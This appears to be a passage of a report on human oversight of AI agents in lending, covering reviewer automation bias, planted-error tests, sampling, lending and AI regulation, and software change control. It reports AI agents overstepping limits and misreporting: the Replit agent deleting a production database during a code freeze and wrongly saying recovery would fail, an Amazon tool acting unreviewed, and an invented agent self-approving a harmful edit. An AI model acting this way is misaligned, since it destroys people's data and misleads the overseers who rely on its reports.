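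One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from judging the pages a search engine returns, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply is plausible for an agent that does something new each week. It is weaker for the lender, whose officers see the same kind of file 400 times a day and might learn where the agent tends to go wrong if somebody tells them the outcomes.

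Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about a reviewer's exhaustion. Chanda and colleagues' results support the point about misplaced trust.

The paper takes its remedies from research on automation and interface design and doesn't test them. Some look cheap for the lender, such as rotating officers between tasks and separating roles so that nobody whose bonus depends on loan volume reviews loans. Others would reduce the time available for review. A ten-minute break every hour would take up a sixth of the officers' time. If each officer spent an hour a day working through one file without the AI for practice, the lender would lose a seventh of its review capacity. But this practice would also test the paper's main claim,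 because it would show whether the officers can still do the job.

Breaks, rotation and separate roles work even when a reviewer's judgement has already declined, which gives them an advantage over training reviewers to notice their own tiredness.

### Four ways to make review real

**Recording a judgement first.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Even so, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a medically important threshold to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. Those 38 changes are 7% of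 all assessments, a share that looks low partly because the total includes the many cases in which the AI gave no reason to switch.

The researchers could count these reversals only because they had the first answers, and the lender would gain the same evidence. But the officer has to form her first judgement independently. If she bases it on the agent's summary, she will miss the tax notice that the agent left out. She would need to open the original records, which takes far longer than writing one sentence.

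**Planting errors.** Airports test their X-ray screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to scans of bags. The lender could do the same with invented applicants whose files contain known mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. With one planted file per officer per day, an officer who misses 6 out of 20 in a month has a measured miss rate of 30%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Judging one officer fairly therefore takes several months, though the six officers together produce 120 results a month.

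Planted errors can also reveal that reviewers aren't shown what they need. Suppose the lender plants a tax notice that the agent will discard, and all six officers miss it. Retraining them wouldn't help, because the notice never reached them. The main weakness of this method is that it tests only for errors somebody has thought of.

A cap of 21 files per officer per day guarantees 20 minutes for each file, but it doesn't ensure that the officer uses the time well. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts followed bad advice, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. A cap also means the lender must decide what to do with the remaining 274 files. He and colleagues recommend deciding this in advance and setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the targets for output.

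A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the officers have stopped reading. Review times help distinguish the two, since approvals that get faster as files get more complicated suggest that officers aren't reading them. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study rejected much of the advice they received and earned no more than those without an AI. If the lender set a target of 5%, officers could meet it by overriding files at random. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that risk, and warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

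The override log can discourage disagreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If an officer can approve with one click but must write a reason to override, the form encourages her to approve. The lender should ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

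Planted errors seem the most useful of the four measures because only they have a known right answer. The lender can use them to check whether the other three are working.

### What a random sample can miss

Reading files after the event costs less than approving each one, and the mathematics is simple. Let `p` be the share of files with an error and `n` the number of files that an officer reads at random. The chance that one file is fine is `1 − p`, the chance that all of them are fine is `(1 − p)^n`, and so:

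`chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1% of files contain errors, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is `1 − 0.99^300`, or about 95%. A lender that finds no errors in 300 files can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 100,000 applications a year, that would still allow errors in nearly 1,000 of them.

The formula assumes that the reader recognises every error. If she recognises only 35% of them, roughly the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted a wrong answer with convincing sources, the chance drops to 65%. She would have to read about 850 files to bring it back to 95%.

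Rare errors are a bigger problem, because a sample gives equal weight to every file and some mistakes cost far more than others. These figures are invented:

| Error | Frequency | Cost of each | Cost a year | Chance that 300 files include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee | 1 in 100 | $200 | $200,000 | 95% |
| Loan to a forged business | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | 3% |

The lender would almost certainly find a wrong fee but miss the forgeries, which cost more than twice as much. The officers would need to read about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one forgery. At 6.3 minutes each, that would take all six of them 75 working days. It makes more sense to check every applicant's identity with software and send the doubtful cases to a person.

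Errors also come in bursts. Suppose a bad edit affects 5% of files for one week before somebody reverses it. That is 100 bad files in a year of 100,000, and a sample of 300 spread over the year has only a 26% chance of including at least one. Reading 60 files from the week after the edit would give a 95% chance of finding one. So the lender should take an extra sample whenever somebody changes a rule or a model, and keep the ordinary random sample for problems that nobody expects.

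Putting these together, the officers might spend their 2,520 minutes like this:

- 40 exceptions at 30 minutes each: 1,200 minutes
- 20 random files at 30 minutes each: 600 minutes
- one officer monitoring the agents all day: 420 minutes
- rejected evidence and practice without the AI: 300 minutes

At this rate, the random sample reaches 300 files in 15 working days. Officers would not read the other 340 files each day, except where an applicant had a legal right to human review. The record for each unread file should state that software made the decision under the workflow owner's authority.

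### Overall accountability or a person in each loop

Some financial regulators seem open to a plan of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. A regulator who took that view would care less whether an officer signed each loan than whether someone at the lender answers for the whole process.

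The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports similar views from three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would save money on reviewers, but the figure of 6.3 minutes a file gives them a reasonable case.

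Accountability can also suffer when a person reviews the output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) challenges the assumption, common among US policymakers, that human review keeps accountability intact. The lender's officer would still risk becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

One reason to keep a human reviewer is to protect the applicant. An officer who reads the file can prevent harm, whereas a senior manager's accountability usually matters after the harm is done. Reviewers do sometimes succeed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, but it also reports an experiment in which people failed, over several rounds, to learn to disregard poor recommendations.

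A firm that removes its reviewers may also lose early warnings of problems. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* quotes the New York Federal Reserve's chief risk officer describing a firm's culture as "a backup system for judgement". Staff who handle real files notice oddities that nobody wrote a test for, which managers looking only at totals may miss.

In Investment Week, David Rundle found the regulator's expectations of senior managers unclear. While they stay that way, a manager's overall accountability is also a weak replacement for the officer, and applicants could gain very little from it.

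Green's proposal is more demanding than either position. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. A private lender has no equivalent of a public vote, but it could give the same evidence to its board and its regulator. It would report the share of planted errors that officers caught at each point where they sign.

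The share of planted errors that officers catch seems a better test than whether a person is present. If officers catch most of them at a given step, the lender has a strong reason to keep officers there, even if they slow the work. If they catch one in twenty, applicants lose almost no protection when the lender drops the officer's signature, and the workflow's owner can no longer use that signature as evidence that somebody checked.

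## What lending law requires to be recorded and explained

Whether the lender may drop an officer's signature depends partly on the law where it lends. That law also determines what the lender must tell an applicant and how long it must keep the file. Most such requirements protect applicants whom a lender refused or treated unfairly. The bakery got its loan, so few of these rules would have required the lender to explain anything.

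They matter more to a business that the matching rule harmed in the opposite way. Suppose a garage with annual revenue of $600,000 applies for a loan. An agent links it to a stranger's $22,000 tax notice, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender estimates that the rule makes 920 such false links a year.

### What an American lender must tell the garage

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which covers both business and consumer loans. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires lenders to give reasons for adverse action, which chiefly means refusing credit or making its terms worse.

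For a business with revenue of $1 million or less, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to give its decision. If it refuses the loan, it can give its reasons then or tell the business of its right to ask for them. The business has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to answer. If a garage completed its application on 1 April, it might not learn until 30 July that it was refused because of a tax debt. A larger business gets a decision "within a reasonable time", and gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

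The reasons must be specific, must be the main ones, and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In its letter, the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score. If it used a credit report, it must say what in the report counted against the applicant. The Bureau's commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone.

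The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. "Unpaid taxes" would probably be a lawful reason to give the garage, even though the garage owes nothing, because the lender did consider a tax debt. It would also be useful, because the owner could reply that the debt isn't his.

For credit scores, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who barely passed, or with all applicants. As with the florist's reference applicant, the choice can change the main reason. These figures are invented:

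| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 28 | 45 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls further short on card use (20 points) than on credit history (13 points). Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls further short on credit history (30 points) than on card use (25 points). A letter with two reasons would list both factors in either case. If the score had thirty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant is told about.

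An AI agent that reads a whole file doesn't fit clearly into either category the commentary deals with, scoring systems or human judgement. For human judgement, the reasons must come from what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If an officer refuses the garage's application after reading an agent's summary, she has reviewed the summary, but the agent may have recommended refusal because of something that isn't in it, and its own account of its reasons may be wrong. Under the commentary, reasons come from both the score and the person when both contributed to a refusal, so the cautious course is to record both the agent's reasons and the officer's.

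In Circular 2022-03, the Bureau took the position that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on its sample form when the real reason isn't listed. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. These may have included one or both circulars, so a lender should check the Bureau's list before citing either. Even without the circulars, the regulation and its commentary require specific and accurate reasons.

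### What changed in Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB published amendments to Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concern discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons isn't among them. The CFPB's commentary on notices still lets lenders follow the fuller notice rules for small businesses with all business applicants.

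One of the changes does affect the matching rule. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others. The Bureau now reads the Act as not covering such effects. On that reading, a neutral rule is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it to favour or harm people on that basis.

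If false links mostly affect owners from ethnic groups with few surnames, the lender may therefore not be breaking this federal law, but it could still be breaking a state one. The amendments do not change state discrimination laws or the federal law on housing (Mondaq, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The federal change may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued the Bureau over the amendments on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

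The amendment also makes recorded reasons more valuable to the lender. If the legal question is intent, a dated note explaining why the lender chose 0.92 is good evidence. The software-writing agent left no such note, so the lender would have to argue about the intent behind an edit that no person made.

### How long the file has to last

CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* sets these minimum periods, which run from the day the lender tells the applicant its decision:

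| Applicant | How long the lender must keep the file |
|---|---|
| Consumer | 25 months |
| Business with revenue of $1 million or less | 12 months |
| Larger business | 60 days, or 12 months if it asks within that time for reasons or for the file to be kept |

A separate part of the regulation can set different retention periods for some business loans. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the file until the matter ends.

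These periods are much shorter than the time applicants have to sue. *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (Federal Register, 2011) records that Congress extended the limit for civil actions from two years to five. The garage could sue in the fourth year, three years after the lender had lawfully destroyed its records. The lender would then have lost the evidence for its own defence too. Keeping five years of documents is cheap at a terabyte a year, though privacy is a reason to restrict who can open them.

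It is less certain what the file must contain. The lender has to keep the application and any other recorded information "used in evaluating the application". The garage's false tax notice clearly qualifies, because the lender refused the loan over it. It is doubtful whether the bakery's real notice does. The lender could say that it never used the notice, since the agent set it aside. An examiner could reply that comparing the names was part of the evaluation. The examiner's reading seems better, because otherwise a lender could discard any evidence it had ignored. The wording doesn't settle the point, so it is safer to keep such documents with the rest of the file.

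The record-keeping wording is broader for some less important applications. If an applicant withdraws before a decision, the lender must keep all the recorded information it has about that applicant, including information it did not use.

Two allowances for computer use in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* may also lead the lender to keep too little. A lender that decides mechanically, using only items entered from the written application, may keep just those items. This allowance doesn't fit the agents, because they fetch tax and credit records from outside. A lender also needn't keep a paper copy of a document it can promptly regenerate. That works for a letter printed from stored data but not for an agent's decision, since the agent may decide differently the second time.

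A lender could comply with Regulation B by keeping a folder of documents and a letter for each refusal. The regulation does not require a log of the steps in between, such as which agent read what.

### Bank guidance that leaves the agents out

Federal regulators also have expectations for the models banks use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

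Under the guidance, a bank should state what each model is for, test it before use, monitor it afterwards and set out who is responsible at each stage. People with enough independence and standing to force a change should challenge each model. The bank should also keep an inventory of its models and documentation to help it track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. In the invented lender's case, the document-sorting agent and the rule that compares a name score with 0.92 hid the bakery's tax notice. If the lender were a national bank, its conventional credit score would be covered, but the agent would not be, and the rule probably would not be either.

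The same footnote still leaves banks to choose suitable controls for excluded tools under their ordinary risk management. The agencies promise not to criticise even a covered bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

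### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The term doesn't imply that a bank's software is smarter than people. The framework has sixteen components, covering purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

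A footnote discloses that the OCC prepared the document with AI's help and that "a human", whom it doesn't name, reviewed, edited and approved it.

The first component is a purpose statement. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may record what a system is for, what it isn't for, which data it can reach, and when it must stop and ask a person. The bank may word these limits so that somebody can test them. In the lender's register, the document-sorting agent's purpose was to decide which records belong to the applicant. A testable version would be "May set aside a tax notice only if the name, address and tax number all fail to match." On 12 March the agent compared only the names, so a simple check of the log against this rule would have caught the violation.

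Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the framework's position that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This principle is useful for an agent that is right 85% of the time, because most of its unauthorised decisions will look fine.

The board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An inventory would link each use to its owner, permissions and monitoring. A bank generally remains accountable for AI it buys from a supplier. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* extends that accountability to the supplier's own suppliers, with whom the bank may have no contract.

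The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system came from. The last column of the table below applies the tiers to the invented lender.

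| Tier | Typical profile | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with little or no human involvement, is hard to reverse and has a large effect | Deciding the 340 files a day that no officer would read under a sampling plan |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | Drafting a recommendation on a loan; editing the matching rule |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data | Summarising documents for a credit memo |
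| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer data | Answering staff questions about holiday rules |

A lender that no longer has officers approve every file would therefore move part of its work from the second tier to the first. That doesn't rule out the change, but an examiner would expect stronger controls to replace their signatures.

The third tier looks too lenient here. The framework lists summaries for credit memos as an example of moderate risk, but a summary kept the tax notice from the officer. A summary that determines what she knows influences the loan as much as a recommendation does. Crowell & Moring's lawyers advise classifying a tool by its permissions and effects rather than its label, which would put the lender's summaries in the second tier.

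The framework also calls for human review to be more than "a nominal click". Reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, which is close to Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed test of a real owner. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the explainability factor depends on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for duties such as adverse action notices.

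Banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions in later investigations, according to the National Law Review. In a summary of the framework published there, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig suggest recording relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. The lender's log has all of these. The list doesn't mention evidence that the system rejected, though a discarded notice could count as an input.

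The framework creates no enforceable standards. Its wording is mostly "may" and "could", and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who found that nobody was responsible for the matching rule therefore couldn't issue a formal finding on that ground alone. Under standards that took effect two days before the framework, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses material financial risk. An extra $360,000 of expected losses, on top of $45 million, probably wouldn't qualify as material.

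A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, since it lists what examiners are likely to ask about. State supervisors published their own version for state examiners in September.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect in January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 AI law and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including lending decisions. In outline, a business must disclose that it uses such a system and explain an adverse outcome in plain language. It must also let the person correct wrong data and ask for human review, and it must keep records of its compliance for at least three years.

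The right to correct data goes further than Regulation B and would suit the garage's case, since the only thing wrong with its application was a tax debt that belonged to someone else. But the law mainly protects individuals, so the garage may not be able to use it if it is a limited company.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats most systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Systems that assess companies are outside this category, so the bakery would be covered only if one person ran it in their own name. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own agents on a supplier's model may be both.

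Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the closest any lending regime comes to an accepted loss. But the Act doesn't require a named person of suitable rank to sign off on the remaining risk, and the harms it covers don't include the provider's own bad debts.

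Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs described in Article 12 for at least six months if the logs are under their control, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. If the logs were kept for only six months, the entry that hid the bakery's arrears on 12 March could be deleted on 12 September, probably before the bakery missed a payment.

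Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are most of the conditions for a real owner. The list leaves out time, but a lender that gave an officer 34 seconds per step would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support.

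Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a lender relies on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms their interests. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

The EU has delayed the high-risk duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers may disagree about when it takes effect for lenders. Data protection and consumer credit law already require much of the same.

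### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

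In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. Lenders could previously argue that a bureau only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision. The Court rejected that argument because the bureau would then owe her no explanation, and the lender wouldn't have the information to give one.

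The same reasoning could apply inside the lender. If officers nearly always follow the agent's recommendation, a court may decide that the agent made the decision and that the officer's signature was a formality. European data protection authorities already say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with authority to change the outcome. The lender would need evidence that its officers' involvement meets this standard, such as its override log and the results of its tests with planted errors.

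In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court decided that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

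Under Regulation B, an American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation, but a European lender may have to explain how residence affected the result, including "how far different data would have changed the outcome". This is a counterfactual test, which the lender can run properly only if it kept the file, the rules and the model version.

### A right to a person, even when a person signed

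The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages or business loans. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must also tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

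The consumer's right under the directive applies to any decision that "involves" automated processing, even if an officer signs it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender can try to avoid it by adding an officer.

Suppose the invented lender made consumer loans in Europe at the same volume and refused 200 applicants a day. If 5% of them asked for a review and each review took 30 minutes, the lender would need five hours of an officer's time a day. That is manageable, but the review would achieve little if the officer read only the same summary as before. To correct a case like the garage's, she needs the original tax notice and the agent's basis for linking it to the applicant. If an agent discarded good evidence, such as proof of a repaid debt, she needs the record of rejected evidence.

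### Canada and Singapore

Unlike SR 26-2, Guideline E-23 from Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers explicitly includes AI in its definition of a model. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and calls for an inventory that lists each model's owner, risk rating, limits and any exceptions to its approved use. A recorded exception is a modest form of accepted risk, because somebody has to approve it. The guideline is not legislation, but the supervisor expects institutions to follow it.

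The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that also cover generative AI and agents. They would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The UK instead assigns responsibility to named individuals through its senior managers regime.

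### What the rules leave out

| Regime | Owner | Log | Reasons | Rejected evidence | Accepted loss | Retention | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | No | No | Yes, for adverse action | Only if "used" | No | 60 days to 25 months | Yes |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Defined roles | No | Model's design and limits | No | No | None set | No, and excludes AI agents |
| OCC framework (US) | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Not specified | Overall risk appetite only | None set | No |
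| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Compliance records | Yes, for adverse outcomes | Right to correct data | No | 3 years | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers | Yes | Role of AI and main elements | Not specified | Remaining risk, with no named signatory | 6 months for logs | From December 2027 for credit scoring |
| GDPR (EU) | The organisation | No step-by-step log | Logic behind the result | Right to correct data | No | No longer than necessary | Yes |
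| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | No | No | Yes, on request | Applicant can give their own view | No | Left to other law | Yes, through national law |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Yes | Model records | Depends on risk | No | Approved exceptions | None set | Supervisor's expectation from May 2027 |
| Singapore's proposal | Board and senior managers | Inventory and model records | Depends on risk | No | No | None set | No |

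The table's columns for rejected evidence and accepted loss have the fewest entries. No regime in the table clearly requires a lender to list what its agents set aside and why. None requires a named person to sign a statement accepting a specific number of missed debts or false links. The reasons column has more entries, but the duties to applicants mostly arise when a decision goes against them. A lender does not have to give anyone a written reason for approving a bad loan unless its own policy requires one or an examiner asks for one.

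This reflects the purposes of the rules more than an oversight. Regulation B and the GDPR protect applicants, who seldom contest an approval. Bank supervisors worry about losses large enough to threaten a bank, and sixteen extra defaults a year are too few to do that. No law is written for an investigator who wants to know what went wrong with one file.

Legislators could add the missing fields, but lenders can fill required fields with boilerplate. The Bureau warned about sample forms because a lender can tick "unable to verify income" whether or not it describes the case. Lenders might similarly write "none material" in a required box for rejected evidence.

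## Changes that AI makes to software and operating rules

The edit of 26 February that hid the bakery's tax notice was a software change, so none of these lending rules would have stopped it. Operations teams have their own procedures for deciding who may change software.

### Who may change what

Teams usually sort changes into three categories. A pre-approved change, which many teams call a standard change, is routine and low-risk, such as renewing a security certificate. Somebody approves the procedure once, and staff then follow it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. At many firms, a change advisory board of managers and specialists approves or rejects the largest ones. An emergency change goes ahead quickly, usually to end an outage, and staff finish the paperwork afterwards.

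The FCA's *Implementing technology change* examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019:

| Type of change | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The emergency figure may be too low because, as the FCA points out, staff may already have an incident open for the same fault. Some firms classified almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA links heavy use of the category to old technology, but anyone in a hurry also has a reason to use it because the checks are lighter. An AI agent therefore shouldn't be able to classify its own changes as emergencies.

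Teams also use separation of duties, which requires someone other than the author to approve each change so that no one person controls the whole process. Stricter firms have a third person deploy the change (put it into use). A dishonest programmer therefore needs an accomplice, and the approver can catch careless mistakes.

One AI system can write, test and review a change under three account names, so the log looks as if three parties took part. But all three may share the same misunderstanding, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document could reach all of them. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a serious error. If a reviewer misses one in five of these, 1% of all changes are approved with a serious error. If the reviewer is the same model and misreads the request in the same way, it might miss four in five, which raises the figure to 4%, but the log would show a completed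 review in both cases.

### The edit of 26 February

The lender's complaints team had written, "Applicants keep getting linked to other firms' tax debts. Please fix." The software-writing agent raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.92. It wrote twelve tests, each with the names of two different firms, and confirmed that the rule now treated them as separate. The older tests also passed. A second agent, running on the same model, reviewed the edit and found no problems.

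An engineer read the summary, "Reduces false matches; all tests pass", and clicked "Approve". The agent did not need this approval, because it had permission to put its own edits into use.

Everything in the summary was true. The request and the tests both covered strangers' debts but left out the debts that applicants really owe. One test with a real notice scoring 0.88 would have revealed the omission.

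The request should have included the reason for the change, with a count of complaints and a list of possible remedies. It should then have gone to the head of credit modelling, who owns the rule, before the agent wrote any code. Somebody should have recorded the accepted loss after the tests and before the approval. By then they could have counted the real debts that the new threshold would miss and asked the chief risk officer to sign off on missing them. The engineer had no authority to accept that loss, and the screen did not show it.

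### Knight Capital's eighth server

Companies could skip these steps long before AI. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a faulty software release. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the facts.

Knight was preparing its order router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

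Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the programme opened on 1 August, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades.

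The staged release probably revealed little because the customer orders that used the flag arrived only on the last day. Before the market opened that day, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

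Knight also had on file a yearly certificate on its market controls, which its chief executive had signed in March. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice the error, and a supporting report from eight senior employees contained a similar one. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

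The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. An AI agent would probably be good at that check, since comparing eight servers is dull work. But the agent would be no better than Knight's staff at removing code safely if nobody had tested the removal.

### Permissions at Replit and Amazon

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, and then told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

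Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to The Stack, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases and said existing backups could restore a project with one click. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports.

The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the permissions to break it. Separating the databases is a better control because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. The agent's advice about Lemkin's recovery was wrong, which shows why somebody should test a restore before an emergency.

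Amazon disputes much of what journalists have reported about its AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had reportedly let an AI tool make changes on its own, with an operator's permissions and no mandatory second review. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, an error it says could have happened with any tool, and says the outage briefly interrupted one service in one region. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

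In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, including one that locked customers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, published by The Decoder, reports, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day period of extra checks on roughly 335 critical systems.

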